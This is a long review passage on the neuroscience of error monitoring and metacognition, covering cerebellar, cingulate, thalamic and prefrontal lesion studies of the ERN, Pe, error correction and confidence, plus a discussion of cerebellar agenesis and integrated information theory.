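Suppose a pianist's left hand has to jump 16 centimetres to the next note. The motor cortex sends the command to the muscles and a copy to the cerebellum, where the forward model predicts a jump of 16 centimetres. But the arm is tired, and the hand travels only 14. The 2-centimetre mismatch activates the climbing fibres, which adjust the forward model's connections. If each adjustment corrects a quarter of the mismatch, the next prediction for the same command will be 15.5 centimetres, and the pianist can compensate with a stronger command.

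This mismatch differs from the errors discussed in the previous sections. If the pianist misremembers the piece and sends a perfect command for the wrong note, the hand lands where the forward model predicted, so there is no mismatch. To catch this mistake, the brain must compare the prediction with the correct note. It can do so before the note sounds, because the prediction is available as soon as the command goes out. The forward model would then supply the prediction, but the comparison could happen elsewhere.

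This account predicts that without good forward models, the brain should be worse at registering errors quickly but still able to register them later, when other evidence about the response has come in. Cerebellar damage should therefore affect the two brain waves that follow an error differently, weakening the early error-related negativity (ERN) more than the later error positivity (Pe), which goes with awareness of the error.

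### The early error signal after strokes and degeneration

The first evidence came from *Cerebellar lesions alter performance monitoring on the antisaccade task* (Peterburs, Gajda and colleagues, 2012). The study recorded brain activity in people whose strokes had damaged part of the cerebellum while they did a task that requires looking away from a target as it appears. The early negative wave was weaker than normal and the late positive wave was stronger, but the patients' performance was largely intact. One explanation is that their brains had learned to rely on the later process to make up for the earlier one.

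Peterburs, Thürling and colleagues (2015), in *A cerebellar role in performance monitoring*, then gave the task to 16 people with degenerative cerebellar disease and 16 healthy people. The patients' ERN was again weaker, but this time their Pe was about normal and they made more errors. Peterburs and colleagues suggest that a progressive disease keeps undoing the brain's compensation, whereas a stroke happens once and leaves time for recovery.

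The extra errors make the second result harder to interpret. People who often make mistakes may react less to each one, so poor performance could explain the weaker ERN without any fault in monitoring. Brain scans provide some evidence against this explanation. Higher error rates correlated with tissue loss in one set of cerebellar regions, and changes in the ERN correlated with loss in a different set. But such correlations are unreliable with only 16 patients, and they were smaller for the ERN than for error rates. The stroke study is better evidence against this explanation, because its patients had a weak ERN even though they did the task about as well as healthy people.

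Another study of eye movements, *Anti-Saccades in Cerebellar Ataxias Reveal a Contribution of the Cerebellum*, tested 22 patients with a different mix of cerebellar diseases. They too looked the wrong way more often than healthy people, but they corrected their errors at a normal rate. Some mechanism for correcting wrong eye movements must therefore survive cerebellar damage. It needn't involve awareness, because people can correct such errors without noticing them.

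### A magnetic pulse over the cerebellum

Patients differ from healthy people in many ways, and their brains have had months or years to adapt. A magnetic pulse through the skull avoids both problems because it disturbs a healthy brain for a fraction of a second. *Cerebellar Single‐Pulse TMS Differentially Affects Early and Late Error Processing* (Huvermann, Berlijn and colleagues, 2025) used such pulses on 24 healthy adults aged 19 to 30.

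The participants saw one of four Chinese characters at a time and pressed a left or a right button. They then won 20 cents or lost 10. The outcome was random for two of the characters. For the other two, one button won 80% of the time and the other 20%, so people could gradually learn which button was better. In one session the pulses went to the left side of the cerebellum, and in another they went to the top of the head as a control. For one learnable character, the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the character appeared, usually several hundred milliseconds before the response. For the other, it came 100 milliseconds before the feedback.

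The cerebellar pulses did not change how often people chose the better button, but they changed both brain waves, in opposite directions. Late in the task, when people had had time to learn, the ERN differed between errors and correct responses by about 1.9 microvolts in the control session. In the cerebellar session, this gap was less than 0.8 microvolts and no longer statistically significant. The Pe gap grew from about 0.7 to 2.3 microvolts when the pulse came before the response.

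The stroke patients showed the same pattern, but these brains had no time to reorganise, so slow recovery can't fully explain the larger Pe. People might fall back on later evidence as soon as the early signal is poor. Or the cerebellum might normally keep the later response in proportion, just as it keeps a reaching hand from overshooting. The increase remained after Huvermann and colleagues took each trial's ERN into account, which favours a partly separate effect on the Pe.

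The evidence that the pulses reduced the ERN is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The main comparison combined both kinds of pulse, but the later pulse, given before the feedback, came after both brain waves had ended. It could not have disturbed them directly, although it might have impaired the learning on which later error signals depend. The reduction did seem specific to the earlier pulse, but that comparison just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In a previous experiment by the same group, with a different task, pulses weakened the error signal when they came at its peak or just afterwards, but not shortly before it. It is hard to see how one simple mechanism could explain both timing results.

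The control site is also a problem, because pulses to the top of the head may reduce activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the probable source of the ERN, although the ERN looked normal in those sessions. Participants also weren't asked whether they thought they had chosen badly. Without those reports, the larger Pe suggests but can't establish that they were at least as aware of their errors as before.

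### Surprising feedback and wrong answers

Two further studies asked whether the cerebellum handles mismatches that have little to do with movement. Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors*, gave a similar learning task to 21 people with cerebellar degeneration and 25 healthy people. They used a simple model of learning to estimate how surprising each outcome was. If Q is the value a person expects from a choice and R is the reward that follows, the prediction error is

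δ = R − Q,

and the new expectation is Q + αδ, where α is the person's learning rate. Suppose a win counts as 1, the person expects 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.25. A win then gives a prediction error of 0.4 and raises the expectation to 0.7. A person who already expected 0.9 would have a prediction error of only 0.1 from the same win.

Berlijn and colleagues found that in healthy people, brain waves that follow feedback varied with the size of the prediction error after a win. They found no such relationship in the patients. The group difference was only just significant for the earliest of these waves, which peaks 200 to 350 milliseconds after the feedback, but much clearer for the next one.

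Despite the paper's title, the patients learned about as well as the healthy group. Overall, the share of correct choices rose from 60% in the first block to 78% in the last, with no significant difference between the groups. The only behavioural sign of a deficit was subtle. People switched between the buttons less often as the task went on, but this decline was weaker in the patients when feedback came after a delay of 6.5 seconds. The earlier review by Berlijn and colleagues covered 36 studies of learning from feedback, including work on patients and brain scans of healthy people. It found similarly mixed results, with altered learning in only about half of the patients. So a brain signal can lose its normal relationship to surprise while the behaviour that seems to need it continues. Either other circuits compensate, or the signal was never essential to the behaviour.

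The other study, *High cognitive violation of expectations is compromised in cerebellar ataxia* (2025), looked for the mismatch in arithmetic and letters, using three experiments on people with an inherited disease mostly limited to the cerebellum. In the first, 15 patients and 15 healthy people judged whether subtractions such as 9 − 5 − 1 = 4 were correct. Healthy people took 238 milliseconds longer when the answer was wrong, and 831 milliseconds longer when the problem had two steps instead of one. Wrong answers slowed the patients by 160 milliseconds more than they slowed healthy people. A second step slowed the patients by only 79 milliseconds more, a difference that was not significant.

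A wrong answer added about 67% more time for the patients than for the healthy group, while a second step added about 10% more. If the patients had been slower at everything by the same proportion, both percentages would have been the same. The second experiment, with 26 people in each group, used letters. People saw "C M" with the rule "+1" and had to judge whether "D N" was the right result. Wrong answers again slowed the patients disproportionately, by an extra 372 milliseconds, but an additional letter did not. The patients were as accurate as the healthy group in both experiments.

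In the third experiment, 20 patients and 20 healthy people copied strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then judged whether new strings followed them. When the new strings contained few familiar combinations of letters, the patients were worse at telling rule-following strings from the others (d′ was lower by 0.46). When familiar combinations made the judgement hard for everybody, the groups did equally badly. The paper interprets this as a problem with violated expectations that appears only when people have clear expectations. It also acknowledges that the healthy people may have been close to guessing on the harder strings, which would leave little room for the patients to do worse.

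These experiments are good evidence that the cerebellum helps with some mismatches outside movement. They are less direct evidence about self-monitoring, because participants saw the mistakes on a screen rather than making them. Checking a stranger's subtraction requires an expected answer and a comparison, but not a record of one's own actions. The eye-movement studies come closer to self-monitoring, since participants made those errors themselves.

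### Confidence is still untested

A weak ERN also doesn't show that a person has become a poor judge of his own answers. Showing that would require confidence ratings and a measurement of metacognitive efficiency. Published measurements of metacognitive efficiency in people with cerebellar damage are hard to find and may not exist. The d′ in the letter-string experiment measures how well patients did the task, not how well they judged their performance.

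Brain scans offer some hints. *The posterior cerebellum supports the explicit sequence learning linked to trait attribution* reports that activity in Crus 1, a region at the back of the cerebellum, correlated with metacognitive efficiency in one condition of an experiment where people recalled sequences of social actions. *Social thinking is for doing* found that activity in the same region varied with people's confidence ratings when the analysis was restricted to regions chosen in advance, but a search of the whole brain found nothing. These results are a reason to run the test on patients, but they can't replace it.

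If the cerebellum contributes mainly fast predictions about actions, as the forward-model account suggests, patients should have normal metacognitive efficiency when they judge a picture or a memory without time pressure. Their efficiency should be lower when the best evidence of an error comes from the movement itself, as in rapid typing. Lower efficiency on slow judgements would suggest that the cerebellum has a much broader role.

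### People born without a cerebellum

Very rarely, a person is born with almost no cerebellum. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) reports that although the medical literature includes cases with supposedly intact abilities, every well-studied case showed evidence of problems with both movement and thinking. The people walked late, spoke indistinctly, had delayed language and did poorly at school, and their doctors described them as having low intelligence. The paper calls it a "neuromyth" that such people are normal, as popular accounts sometimes claim. If they were, it would suggest that four-fifths of the brain's neurons do very little.

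*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a case study, adds reasons for caution. People described as having no cerebellum usually have small remnants of one, such as part of the central strip or of the fibre bundles that lead into it. Many people with the condition die early, so the few behavioural descriptions come from survivors, and these descriptions don't agree well. Outcomes range from early death to varying degrees of difficulty with movement. The patient in this case also had too many small folds on both sides of the cerebral cortex. When the rest of the brain has also developed abnormally, nobody can attribute a deficit to the cerebellum alone.

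Milder malformations can go unnoticed for decades. *An Adult Case of Poretti-Boltshauser Syndrome Diagnosed by Medical Checkup* describes a Japanese woman whose malformed cerebellum was not discovered until she was 65. She had finished junior high school and worked in factories, but she had been a slow runner as a child and had a mild intellectual disability, with an IQ of 70 when doctors tested her. Her memory had started to fail the year before, so the score may understate her earlier ability. *The neural underpinnings of cognitive and postural profile of a young adult* follows a 41-year-old man whose cerebellum may have been shrunken from birth. His movement, attention and planning got worse over time, so any compensation he had achieved did not last.

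Some of these people can live fairly ordinary lives, though it would be inaccurate to call them normal. The descriptions also concern walking, speech, schooling and general intelligence, and someone with difficulties in all of these might still know well when she has made a mistake.

### The argument about neuron number and consciousness

Defenders of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, cite these cases in a larger argument about consciousness. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it forms a unified whole, with parts that affect one another in ways that separate parts could not. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, but people who lose it remain conscious. The theory's defenders conclude that having many neurons isn't enough for consciousness, and they argue that the cerebellum falls short because its neurons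 are wired into small, nearly independent networks that don't form a unified whole.

People born without a cerebellum have deficits, so they are not normal, but this does little to weaken the argument, which only requires that they be conscious. Nobody disputes that they are. The small remnants of cerebellum would weaken the argument only if a tiny fraction of the usual 69 billion neurons could do the work of all of them.

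A more interesting reply is that a brain that has never had a cerebellum may compensate by developing differently, so its abilities are a poor guide to what the cerebellum does in other people. Fiez and Stoodley similarly argue that adults with cerebellar damage may use spare capacity and other strategies to score within the normal range, even though their thinking has become slower or less flexible. They also point to a double standard. Damage limited to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, tends to cause speech problems from which people recover, yet researchers still regard the area as central to language. These points are a good reason not to dismiss the cerebellum's role in thought, but they are less convincing for consciousness, because adults who suddenly lose much of the cerebellum to a stroke or an operation can be awake and aware without years of adjustment.

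A bigger gap in the argument is that removing the cerebellum tests whether its neurons are necessary for consciousness, not whether they are sufficient. Showing that they are not sufficient would require the opposite case, a working cerebellum in a brain whose other parts have failed. Some patients in a vegetative state come close to this, because they show no sign of awareness after massive damage to the cerebral hemispheres even when the cerebellum is largely intact. But a cerebellum cut off from the rest of the brain couldn't report anything, so the lack of signs is weaker evidence than it seems. The cases do show that awareness doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of neurons lost.

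Neuron count may also be a poor measure of computing power. A granule cell typically has about four short branches that receive signals, whereas a pyramidal cell in the cerebral cortex receives thousands of inputs. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, but almost all of them are granule cells, so the count exaggerates the cerebellum's share of computing power. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the surplus serves the animal's specialised senses and movements. An elephant would score three times as high as a human in a ranking by total neurons because of its cerebellum.

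Even if the argument about consciousness succeeds, it doesn't carry over to self-monitoring, because a system can monitor itself without being conscious. For example, a small image-recognition network that no one supposes is conscious can learn to estimate its own accuracy. The cerebellum may well contribute nothing to awareness and still take part in error monitoring. The ERN was weaker in stroke patients and under magnetic pulses, which suggests that the cerebellum does take part, by sharpening the first error signal. But the Pe was larger than normal in both cases, and about normal in the patients with degenerative disease. The strokes and the pulses affected only part of the cerebellum, so these results don't show how well a person would detect errors after losing most of the brain's neurons.

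Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, whose known role in error monitoring is fairly narrow. This suggests that a brain's total number of neurons is a poor guide to how well it monitors itself. Comparing the cerebellum with the cerebral cortex can't show whether wiring explains this narrow role. The cerebellum lacks the cortex's long-range, two-way links, but the two structures also differ in their types of cell, in where their signals come from and in what they have learned to predict. Damage within the cerebral cortex and its connections is a better test, because one region there can fail while its neighbours, with much the same kinds of cell and wiring, continue to work.

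## What frontal and thalamic damage does to error detection

The error-related negativity (ERN), the early brain wave that follows an error, depends on a loop through the frontal lobes and several deep brain structures. Injuries at many points in this loop weaken or abolish the wave. But people with such injuries can often still say when they have made a mistake, so awareness of an error must depend at least partly on other circuits.

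### The loop behind the fast signal

The ERN probably comes from a part of the anterior cingulate cortex with close links to the areas that control movement. Ullsperger and von Cramon, in *The Role of Intact Frontostriatal Circuits in Error Processing*, describe what the rest of the loop contributes. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, keeps track of the task and its goal. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in each hemisphere, help predict what will follow an action. Their signals leave through a nucleus called the pallidum and reach the cingulate by way of the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain. The cingulate then sends signals to motor areas and back to the basal ganglia.

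When a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, the lateral prefrontal cortex supplies the goal of stopping, and the thalamus passes on a copy of the command sent to the leg. The cingulate can compare the two and register the mismatch before the car speeds up, but it can't make the comparison if either signal is missing.

In one version of the theory, the ERN appears when cells in the midbrain briefly release less dopamine because an action has gone worse than predicted. Parkinson's disease destroys many of these cells. *Doing it Wrong* (Pezzetta, Wokke and colleagues, 2022), a review of 55 studies of neurological patients, found that most studies of Parkinson's reported a smaller ERN. Most studies that tested patients on and off dopamine drugs found no difference in the ERN, and one found a larger ERN off the drugs. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the drugs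 may not restore the brief dips in dopamine that the theory requires.

Timing provides some support for the role of the basal ganglia. *Performance error-related activity in monkey striatum during social interactions* describes recordings from the human pallidum in which a response to errors began before the ERN on the scalp. The paper also reports that some cells in the monkey striatum, the input side of the basal ganglia, signal errors, and suggests that they may receive this signal from the medial frontal cortex. Because the cortex and basal ganglia form a loop, either could influence the other, so timing alone can't show where the signal starts.

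### Losing the signal but still noticing errors

Swick and Turken (2002) studied one patient with a rare injury limited to part of the anterior cingulate. The patient had a much smaller ERN than healthy people and corrected fewer errors. *Error detection in patients with lesions to the medial prefrontal cortex* (Stemmer, Segalowitz and colleagues, 2004) reports on five patients with damage in and around the same region. Three had no ERN in either version of the task, and the other two had one in only one version. Stemmer and colleagues concluded that people can be aware of errors without producing an ERN. Some of their evidence for awareness came from informal observation. Two patients, including one with no ERN, swore, commented or gestured after mistakes.

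Modirrousta and Fellows, in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, tested 19 healthy people and five stroke patients whose damage centred on the upper part of the anterior cingulate. Everyone indicated the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five, and in one block of trials they also corrected any errors as fast as they could. The patients corrected 66% of their errors, close to the healthy group's 68%, but took an average of 709 milliseconds to do so, compared with 223. General difficulty doing a second task doesn't explain the delay, because both groups were equally good at reporting when a frame around the arrows blinked.

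The patients seem to have lost an early warning of errors. In a memory task, they were also much less likely than healthy people to mark a wrong response as uncertain when they made it, although only three patients and four healthy people made enough errors to compare.

The evidence that these patients could still report their errors is weaker. Only four of them could do the reporting task, and they reported 43% of their errors, compared with 64% in the healthy group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval ranges from an 8-point advantage for the patients to a 50-point deficit. Modirrousta and Fellows didn't record brain waves, so nobody knows whether these patients had lost the ERN.

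Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, measured both in the same people. They tested seven men with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate and the neighbouring cortex, seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes, and seven healthy men. Participants classified an arrow while ignoring the arrows above and below it. Half a second after each response, a question mark prompted them to say "correct" or "wrong".

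In the cingulate patients, the early signal differed by only 1.8 microvolts between errors and correct responses, compared with 9.6 in healthy men and 10.6 in the other patients. But the cingulate patients reported their errors as accurately as the other patients. Both groups scored 97.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, close to the healthy men's 99.0. The cingulate patients' error positivity (Pe), a later wave that accompanies awareness of an error, did not differ detectably from that of the other groups.

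The patients' wave after errors was about as large as normal, but the difference shrank because, unexpectedly, a similar wave also followed their correct responses. Maier and colleagues suggest that the cingulate produces the wave by default and needs information from elsewhere to suppress it after a correct response. If the wave itself made people aware of errors, these patients should have called many of their correct responses wrong, but they did not.

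Losing the fast signal may still reduce accuracy just after a mistake. Healthy men and the patients with damage elsewhere made about 3.6 percentage points fewer errors just after a mistake than after a correct response. The cingulate patients made 1.8 points more, even though they slowed down after errors as much as everyone else. This analysis included only six cingulate patients, and the difference from the other patients was barely significant.

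Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, found a different pattern when six patients faced conflict between two abstract rules. Those with more damage to the anterior cingulate adapted normally, whereas damage to the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex eliminated adaptation. The two results are compatible if the cingulate matters more for adjusting after a slip than for choosing between rules.

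### When patients stop correcting their errors

Ullsperger and von Cramon tested other parts of the loop in nine patients with damage to the basal ganglia and seven with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex. Each patient's injury was on one side of the brain and at least 18 months old. The patients did a fast arrow task and were told to correct every error they noticed. In both groups, the ERN was so weak that errors and correct responses produced similar waves over the front of the head.

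The patients with basal ganglia damage corrected 82% of their errors, slightly more than the 75% in a matched healthy group. Four of the prefrontal patients corrected about 90% of theirs, but the other three corrected only 20% on average. The brain waves of those three looked much like those of the other four, so a missing ERN does not predict whether someone will correct an error.

Ullsperger and von Cramon mapped the damage that all three poor correctors shared and none of the good correctors had. It lay mainly beneath the lateral prefrontal cortex, in the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. The damaged fibres probably link the surviving prefrontal cortex with the cingulate and the basal ganglia. Two of the three patients also had damage to the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because patients with putamen damage and an intact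 prefrontal cortex corrected their errors normally. With only three poor correctors, the comparison suggests that damage to these fibres impairs error correction but doesn't prove it.

Patients could also be aware of their errors without correcting them. After the experiment, two of the three poor correctors said that they had noticed pressing the wrong key, though they had rarely pressed the right one afterwards. All the other patients also said that they had noticed their errors.

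Neither patient group had a detectable Pe, although almost everyone reported noticing errors, which doesn't fit well with the Pe as a marker of awareness. A single question at the end of a session is a crude test, and the patients may have overestimated how many errors they caught. Alternatively, they may have become aware of their errors at varying times. In their review *Error awareness and the insula*, Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) explain that such variation can flatten the average Pe, and recommend aligning the recordings with the moment when people report an error.

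### Thalamic damage and unnoticed errors

Damage to the thalamus reduces awareness of errors as well as the ERN, the fast error signal. In *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage*, Peterburs, Pergola and colleagues (2011) gave six patients and 28 healthy people a task in which they had to look away from a target. The patients had a smaller ERN and reported only 8% of their errors, compared with 22% in the healthy group. They still corrected 76% of their errors, close to the healthy group's 81%, and did so at about normal speed.

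Peterburs and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked good information about how their eyes had just moved. In monkeys, a pathway through the thalamus carries copies of eye-movement commands to the frontal cortex. Damage to this pathway causes trouble making two eye movements in a row, because planning the second requires knowing where the first ended. People with thalamic damage have similar trouble. A poor copy would weaken the fast comparison in the cingulate and leave slower processes without the record needed to recognise an error.

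Individual patients don't fit this account neatly. One had a normal ERN but reported only 4% of errors, while healthy people of similar age reported 29% on average. Another had no visible ERN but reported 35%, compared with an average of 13% in a similar healthy group. These are single cases, and the second patient's ERN was not significantly smaller than that of the matched group, whose waves were also small. Still, they suggest that a weak ERN is not why thalamic patients miss their errors.

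A larger study by Seifert and colleagues, with 15 thalamic patients and 16 healthy people, found the same loss of awareness when people responded by hand. The patients reported 39% of their errors and the healthy group 85%, according to Klein and colleagues. Pezzetta and colleagues describe a later analysis of the same patients, in which the effects depended on where the thalamus was damaged. Damage to the nuclei at the front and side, which have strong links with the cingulate, abolished the ERN but only slightly reduced the Pe. Damage to the mediodorsal nucleus, which has dense connections with the prefrontal cortex, abolished the Pe and reduced the ERN less severely. This difference needs confirmation because there were only 15 patients to divide between locations.

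The main studies that measured correction or awareness compare as follows.

| Site of damage | Patients | ERN | Corrections | Awareness of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper anterior cingulate (Modirrousta and Fellows) | 5 | Not recorded | Normal number, but slow | No significant loss in the 4 tested |
| Front of the anterior cingulate (Maier and colleagues) | 7 | Barely separated errors from correct responses | Normal | Normal |
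| Basal ganglia (Ullsperger and von Cramon) | 9 | Greatly reduced | Normal | All said they noticed errors |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex (Ullsperger and von Cramon) | 7 | Greatly reduced | Normal in 4, poor in 3 | 6 said they noticed errors |
| Thalamus (Peterburs and colleagues) | 6 | Reduced | Normal | Reduced |

### Regions or connections?

The ERN can be disrupted even when its probable source is intact. In Maier and colleagues' patients, the damage lay mostly in front of the part of the cingulate that seems to generate the wave. In 2000, Gehring and Knight found a similar pattern in six patients with lateral prefrontal damage, whose correct responses produced as large a wave as their errors. In both groups, the generator still worked but apparently no longer received the information that distinguishes errors from correct responses.

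Evidence from white matter damage suggests the same conclusion. Pezzetta and colleagues describe a study by Hogan and colleagues (2006) of 11 people in whom sickle cell disease had damaged the frontal white matter. Their ERN was smaller than that of people with the disease but no such damage, although the two groups were equally fast and accurate. Seifert and colleagues likewise found the weakest ERN when thalamic damage included the part densely connected to the cingulate.

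Loss of the ERN can be evidence about a particular loop because some brain injuries leave the ERN intact. *New insights into neural networks of error monitoring and clinical implications*, a 2021 review by Lenzoni, Baker and colleagues, found that the ERN tends to be smaller in most neurological diseases. But the seven patients with damage outside the frontal lobes in the study by Maier and colleagues had a normal ERN, even though they had lost about as much tissue as the cingulate patients. In an earlier study by Ullsperger and colleagues, six patients with temporal lobe damage also had a normal ERN, while seven with lateral prefrontal damage did not.

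The amount of lost tissue predicts awareness of errors even less well. The cingulate patients had lost an average of 48 cubic centimetres of brain and still recognised nearly all their errors. Seifert and colleagues' patients failed to recognise most of theirs after damage to the thalamus, which occupies only a few cubic centimetres on each side. Both studies used a similar task with hand responses but collected patients' error reports differently. Size may matter in other ways, but in these studies the location of the damage and the signals it interrupted mattered much more.

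The regions still matter, because the fibres carry their signals. Some loss of error awareness may come from damage to a region that sends signals to several others. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex impairs both the ERN and error awareness. They propose that this region helps work out the correct response after a mistake, and that both the cingulate and the slower process behind awareness use the result. If so, a patient with cingulate damage would lose only the cingulate's use of that result.

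### Other explanations for surviving awareness

The patients may have noticed errors because enough of the damaged region remained. This possibility is a serious problem for studies of one-sided damage. Løvstad and colleagues found a normal ERN in two patients with damage to the upper cingulate, and Maier and colleagues attribute this to the intact opposite side. *Preserved performance monitoring and error detection in left hemisphere stroke*, a large study, also found normal behavioural signs of monitoring despite problems with language and planning, perhaps because the right hemisphere was enough.

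The patients of Maier and colleagues are a better test, because six of the seven had damage on both sides and their ERN had largely stopped distinguishing errors. Any surviving tissue that supported awareness was not producing a useful fast signal. However, much of the upper cingulate was intact, so it might contribute to awareness without producing a normal ERN. Ruling this out would require measuring brain waves and error reports in patients with damage to the upper cingulate on both sides. Their injuries would also need to be recent, because in all the groups with measured brain waves, other circuits had had at least a year to take over.

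The fast signal might also survive but vary in timing, which would shrink it in averaged scalp recordings. Suppose each error produces a wave of 10 microvolts that lasts 50 milliseconds. If the wave always comes at the same moment, the average over many errors is also 10 microvolts. If its timing varies evenly over 200 milliseconds, the average never rises above 2.5. Ullsperger and von Cramon suspect that something like this happened in their patients, and the reaction times of those with basal ganglia damage did vary more than normal. But irregular timing can't explain the results of Maier and colleagues, whose patients had a wave of about normal size after errors and an abnormal one after correct responses.

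People can also notice errors by seeing or feeling what they did. Klein and colleagues argue that awareness of an error comes from combining evidence from many sources, including the copy of the command, the feeling of the movement, its visible result and bodily reactions such as a change in heart rate. They give a central role to the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, because scans show more activity there when people notice their errors. This account explains how patients could recognise an error without the fast signal. Someone who remembers that the arrow pointed left and feels their right hand press a key has enough information to tell that the response was wrong. The account also fits the slow corrections after cingulate damage, because some of this evidence arrives only after the movement.

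The easy tasks in these studies are therefore an important limitation. Healthy people usually notice at least 90% of their errors in arrow tasks, and every group in the study by Maier and colleagues scored close to the maximum. A modest loss of awareness could have gone undetected because other evidence made up for it. Errors are much harder to notice when the eyes move the wrong way and quickly return, or when the stimulus is barely visible. The case that awareness does not need the fast signal would be much stronger if patients with cingulate damage also missed no more errors than healthy people in these harder tasks.

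## What prefrontal damage does to confidence

People with cingulate damage can recognise nearly all their slips in an easy task. Judging how likely an uncertain answer is to be right may depend on another part of the frontal lobes, the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Some people with damage there choose as accurately as anyone else, but their confidence is a much poorer guide to which answers are right. This is the strongest human evidence that self-monitoring needs specialised circuitry.

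### Normal accuracy with less informative confidence

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven people who had lost part of the anterior prefrontal cortex to surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They compared these patients with 11 people who had lost part of the temporal lobe to similar surgery, and with 19 healthy people.

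In one task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. Participants chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A program adjusted the difference in dots so that everyone got about 65% right. In the other task, participants studied a list of 50 words for up to a minute and a half. They then saw a series of word pairs, picked the studied word from each pair, and rated their confidence on the same scale. Each task had 200 trials.

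The three groups were about equally accurate in both tasks and equally confident on average. They differed in metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′), which is 1 when confidence reflects all the evidence behind the choice.

| Group | Efficiency for dots | Efficiency for words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

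For the prefrontal patients, the 95% interval was 0.28 to 0.64 for dots and 0.78 to 1.29 for words. Their loss on dots was clear compared with healthy people, but only borderline compared with the temporal lobe patients (p = 0.059 in one test and 0.044 in another).

Neither the amount of missing tissue nor intelligence explains the result. The typical patient had lost about 50 cubic centimetres of tissue in the prefrontal group and 45 in the temporal group, and the size of the injury did not predict efficiency. The two patient groups also had similar IQ scores.

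### One monitor or several

The prefrontal patients rated their decisions about dots with about half the normal efficiency, but their decisions about words with nearly normal efficiency. This is evidence against a single mechanism that rates every decision, because damage to it should have reduced efficiency about equally for both.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the two losses differed. On the word task, the patients scored 0.05 below healthy people, with a rough 95% interval from 0.44 below to 0.34 above. That interval includes the 0.42 loss they showed on the dot task, so the word task alone can't rule out an equally large loss. A direct test of whether damage affected the two tasks differently provides better evidence, and its result was significant (p = 0.010).

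A general monitor could also produce the split if confidence is harder to rate for dots than for memories. A partly damaged monitor might then cope with memories but fail with dots. Healthy people were also somewhat less efficient with dots, which fits this explanation. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues think the explanation is unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of rating and the measure corrects for accuracy. They agree that only finding patients with the opposite pattern would settle the question.

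Patients with parietal damage might show that pattern. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues describe work in which damage to both parietal lobes altered people's confidence in their memories but left the memories accurate. In healthy people, the volume of the anterior prefrontal cortex predicted how well they judged their visual decisions, and the volume of a parietal region on the brain's inner surface predicted how well they judged their memories. To complete the argument, patients with parietal damage would also have to be good at judging their visual decisions.

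Damage to the monitor's connections could also explain why confidence judgments suffered for sight but not for memory. If the two kinds of evidence reach a single monitor along separate fibres, surgery might cut only the fibres that carry evidence about sight. Several of the patients had damage to the prefrontal white matter, and Fleming, Ryu and colleagues suspect that lost connections contributed to the deficit.

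Brain scans suggest that the brain has both general and task-specific signals of confidence. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 24 healthy people during two tasks that used the same kinds of words and shapes. In one, people chose the brighter of two items, and in the other they chose the one they had studied. The researchers trained a program to recognise high and low confidence from brain activity in one task, then tested it on the other. They found confidence signals shared by the two tasks along the midline of the brain, towards the front and the back. The patterns that predicted confidence in the anterior prefrontal cortex were specific to each task.

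Both kinds of signal would be useful. A driver who is unsure of the way may have to choose between trusting her memory of the route and a road sign she can barely read. To compare them, she needs confidence on a common scale. If she takes a wrong turn, she also needs to know whether her memory or her eyesight was at fault, and she can't learn that from a general feeling of doubt.

The signals may be specific to something narrower than perception or memory as a whole. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* reports that magnetic stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their own decisions about the orientation of faces, but not about the emotion they showed, even though both were visual decisions about faces.

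### Losing the region and keeping the ability

Other people have lost the anterior prefrontal cortex without measurable loss of insight into their decisions. Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018), in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*, tested ten people after surgery for brain tumours. According to Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal*, surgeons had removed the entire right anterior prefrontal cortex from nine of them. The tenth, known as PR, had lost about 200 cubic centimetres from both prefrontal lobes, including the anterior part of each. All ten performed normally when they rated their confidence in perceptual decisions, and they returned to their usual work and social lives.

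Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, describe a man known as R. In 1980, encephalitis destroyed most of his insula, anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex on both sides, along with structures essential for forming new memories. In one of a wide range of tests, an experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose and later sat him in front of a mirror. In others, he looked for himself in old photographs or tried to tell his own actions from someone else's. The researchers concluded that most of his self-awareness was intact, including his ability to reflect on his own thoughts.

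| Study | Cause of the damage | Test of self-monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
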